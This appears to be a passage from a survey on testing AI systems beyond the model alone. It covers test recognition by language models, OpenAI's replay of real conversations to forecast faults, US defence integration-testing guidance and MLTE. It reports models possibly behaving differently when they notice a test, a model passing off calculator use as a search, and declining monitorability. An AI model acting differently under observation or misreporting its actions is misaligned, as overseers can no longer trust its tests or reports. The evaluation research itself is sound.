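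More test cases can't correct this error, because they only make the 9.7% figure more precise. The tester also can't easily look at the unrecognised cases alone. At a recognition rate of 96%, a test of 1,000 cases leaves only 40 unrecognised, and these may not represent the rest because they are presumably the most lifelike. The tester can't always identify them either, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

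If t and u are equal, recognition does no harm. Anthropic asks Claude, in its written principles, to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. The crucial number is therefore the difference between t and u, and cheema fairly objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of its size or direction. The 43% shows that awareness often affects choices, but not in which direction. A model that notices a test might become more careful, or it might become less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake.

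### Replaying real conversations

Another response is to build tests from real conversations, so that the model has few signs that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. A program takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes details that identify the user, and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models with fixed instructions count the known kinds. The team uses these counts to forecast how often each kind will occur after the release, then checks the forecast by repeating the count on real replies.

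The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. GPT-5.2's replies to real and replayed conversations contained similar signs of awareness, while ordinary tests were much easier to recognise:

| Material | A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classed it as a test | GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | GPT-5.2 reasoned about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
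| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | none found | 29.1% |

The 5.4% for real conversations consists of false positives, many of them from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The similarity between the first two rows is good evidence for the method, but GPT-5.2 is much older than Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A more sensitive model might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

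The forecasts were fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For prohibited content, a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's standard test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in seven, about as many as chance would. With 13 cases, the rough 95% confidence intervals are 67% to 99% for the replays and 29% to 77% for the standard test.

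For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues also compared the replays with a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the ones a safety team most wants to know about, but the team could identify those categories only after the release.

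The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. These replays used the right user messages, so most of any remaining error had to come from the replay software, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The team suspects that the replays ran the model through different software from the live service, which would be an integration fault in the test itself, and says it has since fixed this.

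The audit for unknown problems has a shorter track record. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, was released. This is encouraging, but the team ran that audit retrospectively, and the result covers only one fairly common fault.

### Agents, privacy and new uses

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files and networks. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only network access. A judge model then compared real and imitated runs. When the second model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the rate was 49.5%,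 where 50% would be guessing. The researchers used 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own employees, so the results may not apply to customers' systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts for internal coding work, which suggests the method has become part of the company's release process.

Each replay is an open-loop test of a single reply, because the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model and no user reacts to the new one. In preliminary experiments, Williams's team found no meaningful gain from simulating further turns. That may not hold for sycophancy, where a person's confidence and the model's praise could increase together over many messages. Replays of the April 2025 update would probably have included many opportunities for flattery, but OpenAI would still have needed either to count flattery as a fault or to run an audit that detected it.

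Privacy rules limit which conversations the team can use. The team included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business customers and programmers who connect to the model directly. It also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. People may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, in which case the sample would underrepresent the conversations where bad advice does the most harm.

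Outsiders can't use OpenAI's conversations, so the team tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The forecasts' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent auditor could get a useful rough estimate this way, at least for ordinary chat.

A sample of conversations will usually miss rare faults. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service handling a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers therefore still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and serious failures, including some that a model may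 recognise as tests.

To count some faults, testers also have to read the model's written reasoning, because a mistake and a deception may look the same in a reply. That reasoning may become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

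New uses are probably the hardest limit to overcome, because the stored conversations show what people asked of the previous model. Even between similar models, use changes with the seasons, the news and new features, so Williams and colleagues recommend using the most recent conversations available. They also warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. If a new model can manage week-long projects that the old one could not, the stored conversations will contain few requests for them.

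## US defence guidance on integration testing

In most of these cases, engineers devised their own integration tests, often after something had gone wrong. The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has published guidance that makes integration a separate stage. The department particularly needs this because a contractor may train the model while a separate government organisation tests the finished system.

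The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wrote its integration framework in April 2024 and announced it that May as one of four frameworks (CDAO, 2024). The table paraphrases the definitions in CDAO's slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024).

| Framework | What testers evaluate |
|---|---|
| Model | The model and its data, given what the system and the mission require |
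| Systems integration | The model's functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability within a system |
| Human-systems integration | Whether the system helps people understand a situation, decide and carry out their mission |
| Operational | Representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries |

The separate operational framework avoids the weakness of Chandrasekaran's scheme, which put integration and deployment in a single stage.

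### Five properties of an integrated model

The framework is guidance. The Department of Defense's binding instructions on many of the same points are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. Suppose, for example, that a drone carries a model that marks vehicles in video and sends their positions to a map on a commander's screen.

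*Functionality* is whether the model does its job as part of the system. The drone's software might shrink each video frame before the model receives it, and the map might hide detections with low scores, so accuracy on full-size stored images is a poor guide to what the commander sees. The manual tells testers to link the model's abilities to the system's requirements, run operational test cases on the integrated system, and evaluate the consequences of its errors.

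For ordinary equipment, engineers often measure *reliability* by the time between breakdowns. A model that misses vehicles in fog hasn't broken down, so it would score very well on this measure while failing at its task. Testers must instead define the range of conditions in which the system has to work and collect evidence across that whole range. They must also ensure that someone can detect drift in time, and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

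A learned model also creates new security problems. An enemy could plant bad examples in the training data, paint a vehicle so that the model fails to detect it, or send the model queries to find out how it behaves. The manual requires live-fire tests to include such attacks and to consider the sensors as well as the model and data.

*Compatibility* is whether the model can run alongside the other parts on the same equipment. The model may have all the memory on a developer's workstation but share a small computer with the navigation software on the drone. Engineers may also have to convert or compress it to make it fit. Testers must set up the trained model on the planned hardware and software, or in another suitable environment, and consider whether conversion or compression has changed its behaviour, as conversion did with Jajal's mismatched models.

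*Interoperability* means that the parts can exchange information and use it correctly. Suppose the map shows detections with a score of at least 0.7, and 90% of these are right. Retraining could raise all the scores, and the map would then fill with false detections even though every message still had the correct format. According to the manual, testers should consider both each model separately and the combined outcome of all the models, and should use the contract to seek access to interface documents and software that imitates other parts.

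The manual also requires tests of the model alone, but it lists what these "may include" and what tests of the integrated system "must include". This emphasis is roughly the opposite of that in the 70 papers Riccio reviewed.

### Adding one part at a time

The CDAO framework recommends building up the system step by step, because a test of everything at once can hide the source of a fault. Five parts have up to ten connections between pairs, so if a test of the whole system fails, testers have up to 15 places to look. If they add the fifth part to four that already work together, they can start with the new part and its connections, which is at most five places.

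Testers need substitutes for the parts they haven't added yet. The Department of Defense manual encourages them to combine real equipment with simulation, partly to make moving from testing the model to testing the system less risky. For the drone, they might begin with recorded video and a simulated map, then replace the video with a real camera, and later connect the real map.

This procedure works less well for a learned model than for ordinary software, because small losses can build up unnoticed. Suppose the drone's model is 90% accurate on its own and loses two percentage points at each of five steps. If testers use a new sample of 500 images each time, chance will often produce a difference of two points, so they could approve every step and end up with a system that is 80% accurate. Comparing each step with the original model, as well as with the previous step, would make the ten-point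 loss obvious. Using the same scenes each time would also help.

The newest part isn't always the cause of a failure, either. At Anthropic, removing a workaround exposed an older fault elsewhere in the serving software. A step-by-step test would have shown engineers when the trouble started, but they would still have had to find the older fault.

### Why testers can't always see inside

The framework lists several obstacles that have little to do with testing technique. Testers may have no access to the model or its training data, and the contractor may hold the rights to both. Companies might not share the details of their interfaces. The system may also lack instrumentation to record what one part passes to the next.

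Without the training data, testers can't check whether their test images are new to the model. Without instrumentation on the drone, testers who saw a vehicle in the wrong place on the map couldn't tell whether the model had given the wrong position or the map software had misread a correct one.

The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers the training data, its documentation and the model's technical specifications. It also tells testing organisations to work with the manager on contract terms for access to the trained model. This is probably the most practical part of the guidance, because once a contractor has signed an agreement that keeps its model private, testers may be unable to test it, however good their method is.

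Developers who know the test questions can tune the model to them, so the manual calls for two test sets. Developers and testers share one so that they measure the model in the same way. Testers withhold the other from developers, and it must include new kinds of examples as well as ones that resemble the training data.

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that the separation between developers and government testers makes many research methods unsuitable for defence programmes. In *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, Lewis (2024) says that three disconnected groups carry out contractor testing, developmental testing (by the government while engineers are still building the system) and operational testing. If the operational testers trace a failure to the model, the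 work may have to go back to the contractor.

Lewis also lists what each side says it lacks, some of which the other could supply. Model developers complain that they get no requirements, no information about the system and no representative test data. The software engineers who have to integrate the model say they don't know how to test it and have neither data nor documentation.

### Agreeing on requirements first

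*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) introduced Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, or MLTE (pronounced "melt"), a process and free software package for getting the two sides to talk before testing starts. The team, from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to prevent problems such as a data scientist delivering an accurate model that turns out to be too slow for the product.

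According to the MLTE website, in the current version model developers and the people responsible for the system first fill in a "negotiation card". It records the system's goals, the harm from each kind of error, the rights to the data, the hardware, the format of inputs and outputs, and the requirements the model must meet. Developers then train a model and check whether it beats an agreed baseline. If it doesn't, they review the card for anything that needs to change before they retrain.

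A model that beats the baseline then undergoes a wider set of tests based on the system's needs. The software stores the results and produces a report. If the people responsible for the system are not satisfied, the two sides negotiate again, and they may conclude that the requirement was unrealistic. Allowing for this is sensible because the first draft of a requirement for a learned model is often a guess.

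### From a time limit to a test

A requirement such as "the system must be fast" is too vague to test. MLTE uses *quality attribute scenarios*, a method from software architecture that divides a requirement into six parts. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) explains how to turn each part into a piece of a test.

In an example in the MLTE negotiation card, an analyst submits a voice recording and the model has at most five seconds to look for other recordings of the same speaker. Such a limit might come from how soon the analyst needs an answer. If the analyst needs it within eight seconds (an invented figure), and sending the recording takes one second, fetching the matching records takes 1.5 and displaying them takes 0.5, the model has five seconds left. The last column below shows one way to build the test.

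| Part of the scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | An audio recording | Use recordings as long as those that analysts submit |
| Source | The analyst's application | Use the application's file format |
| Environment | Normal operations | Run on the planned server with its usual other work |
| Artifact | The model | Load the version intended for release |
| Response | Inference (producing an answer) | Time each run from input to output |
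| Response measure | At most five seconds | Fail any run that takes longer |

No number of runs can prove that the model will never exceed five seconds. The two sides therefore also need to agree on what share of answers can be slow. If the limit is 1%, 299 randomly chosen recordings without a slow answer are enough for 95% confidence that the model meets it, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

Even then, the system can fail. Suppose the model always takes four seconds and the server handles one recording at a time. If two analysts submit recordings together, the second recording spends eight seconds at the server, and the analyst gets an answer after 11 seconds. The model has passed its test, and its developer has done nothing wrong. Someone has to test the connected system with several analysts at once, just as Silverline had to time the network as well as the model.

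Brower-Sinning's team give other examples for an imaginary app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. Visitors borrow cheap devices with 512 MB of memory, so the tests run the model on one of these devices to check that it fits in memory and uses no more than 30% of the processor, which an accuracy score from a laptop would not show.

Their test for blurred photographs is weaker. It requires the model to do equally well on blurred and clear images, checked with a significance test. Presumably the model passes if the difference is not significant, which would make a small test easier to pass than a large one. With 50 images of each kind, accuracy could fall from 90% to 80% without a significant difference. With 200 of each, the same fall would be clearly significant. A better test would set the largest acceptable fall in accuracy and require enough images to rule out a larger one.

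### What a component test can't measure

In February 2026, *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* added a list of 30 properties, in seven categories, to MLTE. Lewis and her colleagues made the list because an international standard for AI quality mixes properties of the model with properties of the whole system. One system property is "co-existence", or whether a product can share equipment without harming other products. A model's developer can't test co-existence alone, but it can lead to limits on the model's speed or memory that the developer can test.

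The team merged 163 properties from standards and earlier studies into 80 groups. They judged that 44 could be tested on the component alone. The other 36, or 45%, have to be tested in the system, although many of them still lead to requirements for the model. This split is a matter of judgement, and the reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate, but it gives a rough idea of how much even a very thorough component test must leave out. The team also removed scalability, the property that failed in the example with two analysts, because they considered it mainly a system property.

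*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* includes a survey of 22 invited practitioners. When asked which properties they test or should test, they mentioned accuracy far more than any other property, in about 19% of their answers, and latency in about 6%. They rated response time among the easiest properties to test, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why they mentioned accuracy so much more often. They ranked portability among the five least important properties. The faults in converters and serving software suggest that portability should rank higher, at least for teams that move a model to new hardware.

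All 22 agreed that considering such properties leads to the early detection of more problems, but they were responding to a favourable statement in a survey that did not count faults. Several teams adopted MLTE at an organisation whose models often failed during integration and operation, and Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that it helped the teams catch failures earlier. Lewis reports "very positive feedback and results" from the Army centre that helped to develop MLTE. Neither account gives the number of failures before and after adoption.

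### Rules and guidebooks since 2024

The department's later documents differ in what they cover and whether programmes have to follow them:

| Document | Date | Subject | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Yes |
| AI guidebook | February 2025 | Developmental testing of AI-enabled systems | No |
| Autonomy guidebook | September 2025 | Developmental testing of autonomous systems | No |
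| Manual 5000.103 | February 2026 | Developmental testing of cyber security | Yes |

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) discusses the CDAO's frameworks. It advises involving testers from the start of development because traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. According to the guidebook, ordinary software testing is enough for AI that follows hand-written rules, because inferring the system's behaviour from a component's behaviour poses no special difficulty.

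*DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) extends the non-binding advice to autonomous systems, which act without direct human control. The Department of War does sometimes make rules for developmental testing binding, as in its cyber manual, *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026). For AI, the detailed advice on this earlier stage of testing, when integration faults are usually cheaper to fix, is still in guidebooks.

Manual 5000.101 also has a large gap, because it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department planned to add them once testing procedures had matured. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed no change to the manual. The AI guidebook likewise leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions. Yet the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which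 audits the government for Congress, included agentic AI among the uses it examined for *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. The binding rules therefore probably don't cover some of the systems whose harnesses most need integration tests.

### When testing is enough

The CDAO's framework gives few numerical criteria and doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The binding manual requires testers to define their own criteria for adequacy. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match the environment where the system will operate. Chandrasekaran's team found that existing methods lack the second measure, so the manual at least suggests measuring the right quantity, but it doesn't provide a formula or a pass mark.

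The manual lets each programme choose its own pass criterion, which makes sense because a drone and invoice-sorting software carry very different risks. However, a programme short of time can choose a lenient criterion and still comply. The manual does provide some outside control for systems on a special oversight list, where the department's director of operational testing must approve any departure from the procedures.

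Programmes have reasons to hurry. GAO says the department's January 2026 AI strategy seeks to prioritise speed. A directive from the same month put the CDAO in charge of "eliminating blockers", meaning policies and other barriers to trying out and fielding AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. The CDAO also wrote the integration framework. Both duties are compatible if testing finds faults early enough to prevent delays, but a manager with a deadline may see a long test as a blocker.

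Staffing may also be a constraint. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI around then. GAO also found problems with collaboration and recommended clearer roles. These findings concern the oversight of responsible AI in general, so they don't show that any programme skipped an integration test.

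Outsiders cannot easily tell how many programmes follow the guidance. The CDAO website still linked to the frameworks in July 2026, but that does not show that programmes were using them. By November the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the new office to publish as much as its predecessor had. Moss and Henriquez Sanchez (2026), engineers at the research organisation MITRE, proposed a method for testing integration continuously throughout a defence programme.

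No published study seems to compare defence programmes that follow the guidance with programmes that don't. Lewis's 2024 plan for extending MLTE to all three groups of testers includes a measure that could help, the time from the end of developmental testing until a system passes all its operational tests. If step-by-step integration works, that time should fall, because testers would already have found more of the faults. But it would also fall if the operational tests became easier, so researchers would also need to count the faults found at each stage and after the system enters service.

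## Why research on the later stages lags

The 2023 claim describes a shortage of research without explaining it. Researchers and engineers have since suggested several causes, and the cases above make it possible to compare them.

Researchers publish few general methods for testing connected systems, and many developers do little of this testing themselves. These two shortages can have different causes. For example, a company's secrecy can keep academics from studying its product, but the company's own engineers could still test it.

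| Explanation | How it would favour component tests | What should follow if it is a main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Running a model on stored data is much cheaper than running a whole system | Cheap integration tests should be common |
| Access | Outsiders can download models but not most commercial products | Companies should publish more about deployment than academics do |
| Missing requirements | Labelled data supply right answers for the model, but nobody has defined right behaviour for the system | Testing should be thorough where right behaviour is easy to define |
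| Poor transfer | A result from one system may not hold for another, so fewer readers need it | Methods that work on many systems should still be common |
| Separate teams | Model developers stop at the model, and product developers don't know how to test it | Teams without this split should test the connected system well |
| Publication rewards | Reviewers can easily compare scores on a shared benchmark | Researchers should favour such scores even when they study practical uses |
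| Evidence outside journals | Engineers describe failures in company posts that literature searches miss | Wider searches should find much more |

### The cost of running a whole system

Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours to simulate more than 700 driving scenarios, whereas an open-loop test on recorded images needs no simulator. They write that researchers designed most neural-network testing techniques for open-loop use, or at least tried them only there, partly because open-loop testing resembles the usual accuracy check and suitable data are easy to get.

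Still, 350 hours is about two weeks on one desktop computer, which a university group can manage. A hospital trial, by contrast, would need about 27,000 septic patients to detect a modest fall in sepsis deaths, so cost is a very good explanation for the shortage of randomised trials. Cost also fits the system-level papers that Riccio's team found. Nearly all of them concern vehicles, and the car industry's needs have encouraged companies to build detailed simulators.

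Expense doesn't explain the testing gap in agent projects. An integration test with a fake model reply costs almost nothing to run, yet in the ten projects that Xiong's team measured, existing tests ran on average less than half of the code that handles model output.

The main obstacle may be developers' time. In those projects, developers had tested the handling of tool requests, which are easy to fake, more thoroughly than error recovery. This suggests that effort affects what gets tested, though nobody seems to have measured how many hours such tests take to write.

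### Access to products and their users

Academics can download thousands of trained models, but complete products are hard to find even when their code is public. Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Product Beyond the Model*, searched GitHub for finished products that contain an ML component and that ordinary people can use. Automatic filters cut 430,902 repositories to 11,257, and the team inspected about 4,000 by hand and accepted 262. Only one of the first 500 search results for "machine learning" was a product. The team also asked practitioners for examples, including on a Slack channel with 32,000 members, but received only two suggestions, and neither qualified.

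Ul Haq's team had similar trouble. The three steering networks they used were the only public ones they could find that were both accurate enough and compatible with their simulator.

Nahar and Zhang's team argue that this shortage affects what academics build, because researchers have plenty of models and notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) to try new tools on, but too few products. Their argument is supported by what happened after popular language-model agents appeared with open code: several groups studied the agents' tests within a few years. However, researchers may also have chosen agents because they were fashionable.

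Open-source code helps researchers study integration more than deployment, because it doesn't show how people use the product. Of the 30 products that Nahar and Zhang's team studied closely, 29 collected no data about their own operation.

AI companies have deployment data, so if access were the main obstacle, they should publish more about deployment than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six US universities. It reports that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of university papers.

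Strauss's team think commercial incentives are partly responsible, since a company that publishes its product's faults may lose customers or attract regulation. This is plausible, but the team measured what companies publish, not their reasons. The measure is also rough because it relies on keyword searches of titles and abstracts. A paper that tests a model on stored medical questions could count as later-stage research, while one about a misconfigured server might not.

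In OpenAI's replay experiments, forecasts based on a public collection of conversations, which outsiders can use, were less accurate than forecasts based on the company's own conversations, but still useful.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations and found that the requirements model developers received rarely went beyond accuracy and data security. Three interviewees mentioned a limit on response time, and one of them also had a limit on memory. Others said that ignoring speed or scalability had caused problems during integration and operation.

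When several models work together, it may be unclear which one has failed. Kästner and colleagues describe a system that captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model had detected a blender that wasn't there, but with low confidence. The second wrote an implausible sentence about it, which ranked 108th among its 500 suggestions. The third chose that sentence anyway. Every model contributed to the mistake, and there is no requirement for how far each should compensate for the others.

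Ordinary software has the same problem. Kästner's team give the example of two plug-ins for WordPress, a program for publishing blogs. One replaces a weather tag with a forecast, and the other turns a colon and a bracket into a smiley. The weather tag ends in those two characters, so the smiley plug-in can break it, although both plug-ins work alone. Telephone engineers faced such conflicts in the 1990s, and researchers held competitions to find them. Vague specifications make integration testing harder, but engineers in other fields developed it anyway.

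The cases give this explanation mixed support. Collisions and lane departures are easy to define, and researchers have tested vehicles far more than other systems. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, and the measured accuracy of the sepsis alert depended on the definition of sepsis. But a converted model should clearly match the original, and a git message should clearly keep all its words. Even so, the converters' own tests would have missed most of the mismatches that Jajal's team found.

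The lack of a system specification doesn't by itself explain why researchers concentrate on components, because the model has no specification either. But the model does have labelled data, which researchers can conveniently use in place of one.

### Results that hold for one system

Both findings and repairs can be specific to one system. A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold, and the rules that Ul Haq's team learned for one steering network didn't suit the next. Kästner and colleagues note that if several parts of a self-driving car output different speeds, engineers can make the car use the lowest, but that such solutions are difficult to transfer to other fields. A journal editor might reasonably consider such a result too narrow to publish.

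Component results don't transfer well either. The popsicle-stick inspector's F1 score, for example, halved on site. A benchmark score looks more general because many researchers use the same data. Some methods for the later stages also work on many systems. Engineers can compare any converted model with its original, and one test generator, HarnessTester, found bugs in many kinds of agents. Poor transfer is a reason to publish fewer case studies, but a weak reason to neglect methods for the later stages. Nobody seems to have checked whether reviewers reject papers because their results don't transfer.

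### Tests that neither team owns

The interviews by Nahar and Zhou's team show how tests can be missed when work is split between teams. Several model developers said they were responsible for delivering an accurate model, but not for integration tests or tests in service. In several organisations, the product team hadn't planned to test the whole system either, or improvised its tests. Some established software companies gave the job to a separate quality team that had never tested machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from their systems in use.

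At one company, the model and product teams had made different assumptions about the model's inputs. They found out late in the project, after a lot of discussion.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) used 20 interviews to identify 140 cases in which someone's wrong assumption about part of a system had caused problems. In 14 of them, the people integrating the model lacked suitable test cases or test data. One software engineer could never find out from the data scientists "what would be some reasonable test we could run against them".

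Even when data scientists handed over test data, it sometimes specified exact outputs where the engineers needed an acceptable range, and left out errors and unusual inputs. Yet in a follow-up survey of 31 people, 14 of the 16 data scientists and all ten software engineers rated sharing tests as important or very important.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, but it can't show how much of the shortage comes from the division between teams. Lewis and colleagues counted a problem only if sharing information would have prevented it, so they were bound to find communication failures. Nearly half of their survey respondents had also taken part in the interviews. At several organisations, Nahar and Zhou's team could interview only one person, who may have given a one-sided account.

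It would help to look at products whose developers aren't divided in this way. Nahar and Zhang's 30 open-source products come close. Thirteen of them had a single core contributor, and people commonly changed both the machine-learning code and the rest. If division were the main cause of poor testing, these products should have had a good mixture of tests. The team found:

| Practice | Products (of 30) |
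|---|---|
| Tests of ordinary software functions | 23 |
| Tests of the model | 8 |
| Checks on the data | 2 |
| Monitoring of the model in use | 1 |

In the study, developers tested the model less than the ordinary software, which is the opposite of the imbalance in the research literature. The comparison is inexact because the study doesn't count integration tests separately. Testing the model less was partly reasonable, because 13 products relied entirely on models from other people, who may have tested them already.

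The developers' training probably matters too. Of the 92 core contributors whose background the team could identify, 74 were software engineers and ten were machine-learning specialists. Perhaps people mostly test what they have learned to test. Lewis and colleagues observe that test cases are a common idea in software engineering but not among data scientists. Tests should also check quality attributes, which are properties beyond basic function. In the survey for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, more than half of the 22 practitioners either didn't know about these attributes or had only read about them.

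Nahar and Zhou's team saw data scientists working in isolation even within small teams, so putting everyone in one team may not be enough. There may also be too few engineers. A practitioner quoted in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) had one software developer for every four machine-learning scientists, which left the developers little time to help. A 2025 literature survey, *State-of-the-Art and Challenges of Engineering ML-Enabled Software Systems* by Assres, Bhandari and colleagues, also emphasises collaboration between disciplines, but it reviews earlier work and so is not independent confirmation.

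This explanation fits hospitals that buy an alert from Epic, and fits defence programmes especially well. Many of the problems Lewis and colleagues heard about involved rewriting a model in another programming language, mostly in government work, where outside contractors build the models. The explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well because each controlled its own model, service and releases, although their internal teams may still have been separate.

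### What papers measure

For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 (90%) used test data with the same distribution as the training data, so the two sets differed only by chance. Only 53 used data with a different distribution, and some used both. All 25 medical-imaging papers tested on same-distribution data, and only four also used data with a different distribution, although moving a model to another hospital is an obvious practical problem.

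Hutchinson's team distinguish *learner-centric* evaluation, which compares learning methods, from *application-centric* evaluation, which tries to predict what will happen when a model is used in a particular setting, with its people and equipment. A shared benchmark suits learner-centric evaluation because everyone uses the same data, so a better score is more likely to come from a better method. But the score does not account for feedback, delays or the people who check the output, all of which matter in application-centric evaluation.

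The evidence that conferences reward benchmark scores is weaker. Hutchinson and colleagues noticed very few papers whose only contribution was a new dataset for an existing task, and they hypothesize that reviewers prefer a new model, task or measure. Published papers can't settle this because they exclude rejected submissions. Researchers may write benchmark papers to please reviewers, or because they are more interested in learning methods than in deployment settings such as hospitals. Comparing acceptance rates for benchmark papers and deployment studies of similar quality would be a better test.

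The focus on testing models alone extends beyond machine-learning conferences. Riccio's team searched only software venues, and most of the papers they found tested a model alone. Researchers may do this partly because it is convenient. For example, anyone could download the steering networks that Ul Haq's team used, which had already appeared in several other testing papers.

Researchers have also neglected *evaluation harnesses*, the programs that run benchmarks by sending test questions to a model and scoring its answers. These differ from an agent's harness, which lets the model do its work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* that earlier surveys examined what to measure but treated evaluation harnesses as interchangeable. The team studied 57 of these harnesses and classified 16,560 user reports, which included questions and feature requests as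 well as faults. The stage at which a harness connects to models, datasets and scoring judges accounted for 41.4% of the reports, and scoring errors for only 8.3%. Five of the 57 harnesses could warn users that a score had fallen since the previous run, and 13 measured the uncertainty in their scores.

Even a component test depends on connections that can fail. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a failure may appear as a small change in the score instead of a clear error, which makes it easy to mistake for a change in the model.

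### Evidence outside journals

Some of the missing evidence is in posts on company or project websites rather than in journals. Anthropic's serving faults, OpenAI's flattering update and Kimi K2's missing tool calls all became public this way. Riccio's search of academic abstracts would not have found such posts. Strauss and colleagues did include research posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they excluded system cards, which OpenAI later used to publish forecasts of how GPT-6 Astra would behave. Their 4% may therefore understate how much companies disclose about deployment.

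A wider search would narrow the gap between research on components and research on the later stages, but would not close it. An incident report usually explains one failure and often omits the figures another team would need, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts do. It can suggest a useful test, but it rarely shows how often that test would catch similar faults elsewhere.

Medicine is an exception to this explanation. Researchers published the main evaluations of the sepsis alert and the eye-screening system in journals, even though each covered a single commercial product. This suggests that a field's customs affect what its researchers publish.

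### Which causes have evidence

Lack of access to products is the best-supported explanation for the shortage of research. Nahar and Zhang's team tried to find products and documented how hard it was. There is good evidence that cost limits research on trials and large simulations, but not on small integration tests. The evidence for two other explanations, publication rewards and commercial caution, shows that certain kinds of paper are rare but not why. There is even less evidence that the poor transfer of findings between systems is a cause, because researchers have shown that results differ between systems but not that this discourages anyone from studying them.

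The best evidence suggests that developers test too little because responsibility is unclear and requirements are narrow. Interviewees described both directly, and some connected them to problems in their own projects. Lack of training is another plausible cause and would also explain the open-source results, but nobody has separated its effect from that of a lack of time.

The causes probably reinforce one another. A product team that asks only for accuracy gives the model team little reason to test anything else, and researchers who can study only one or two products can't find out which testing methods transfer to others. This may be why removing a single obstacle seems to have limited effect. Open-source agents, for example, have public code and tests that take few resources to run, yet many still have large gaps in their testing.

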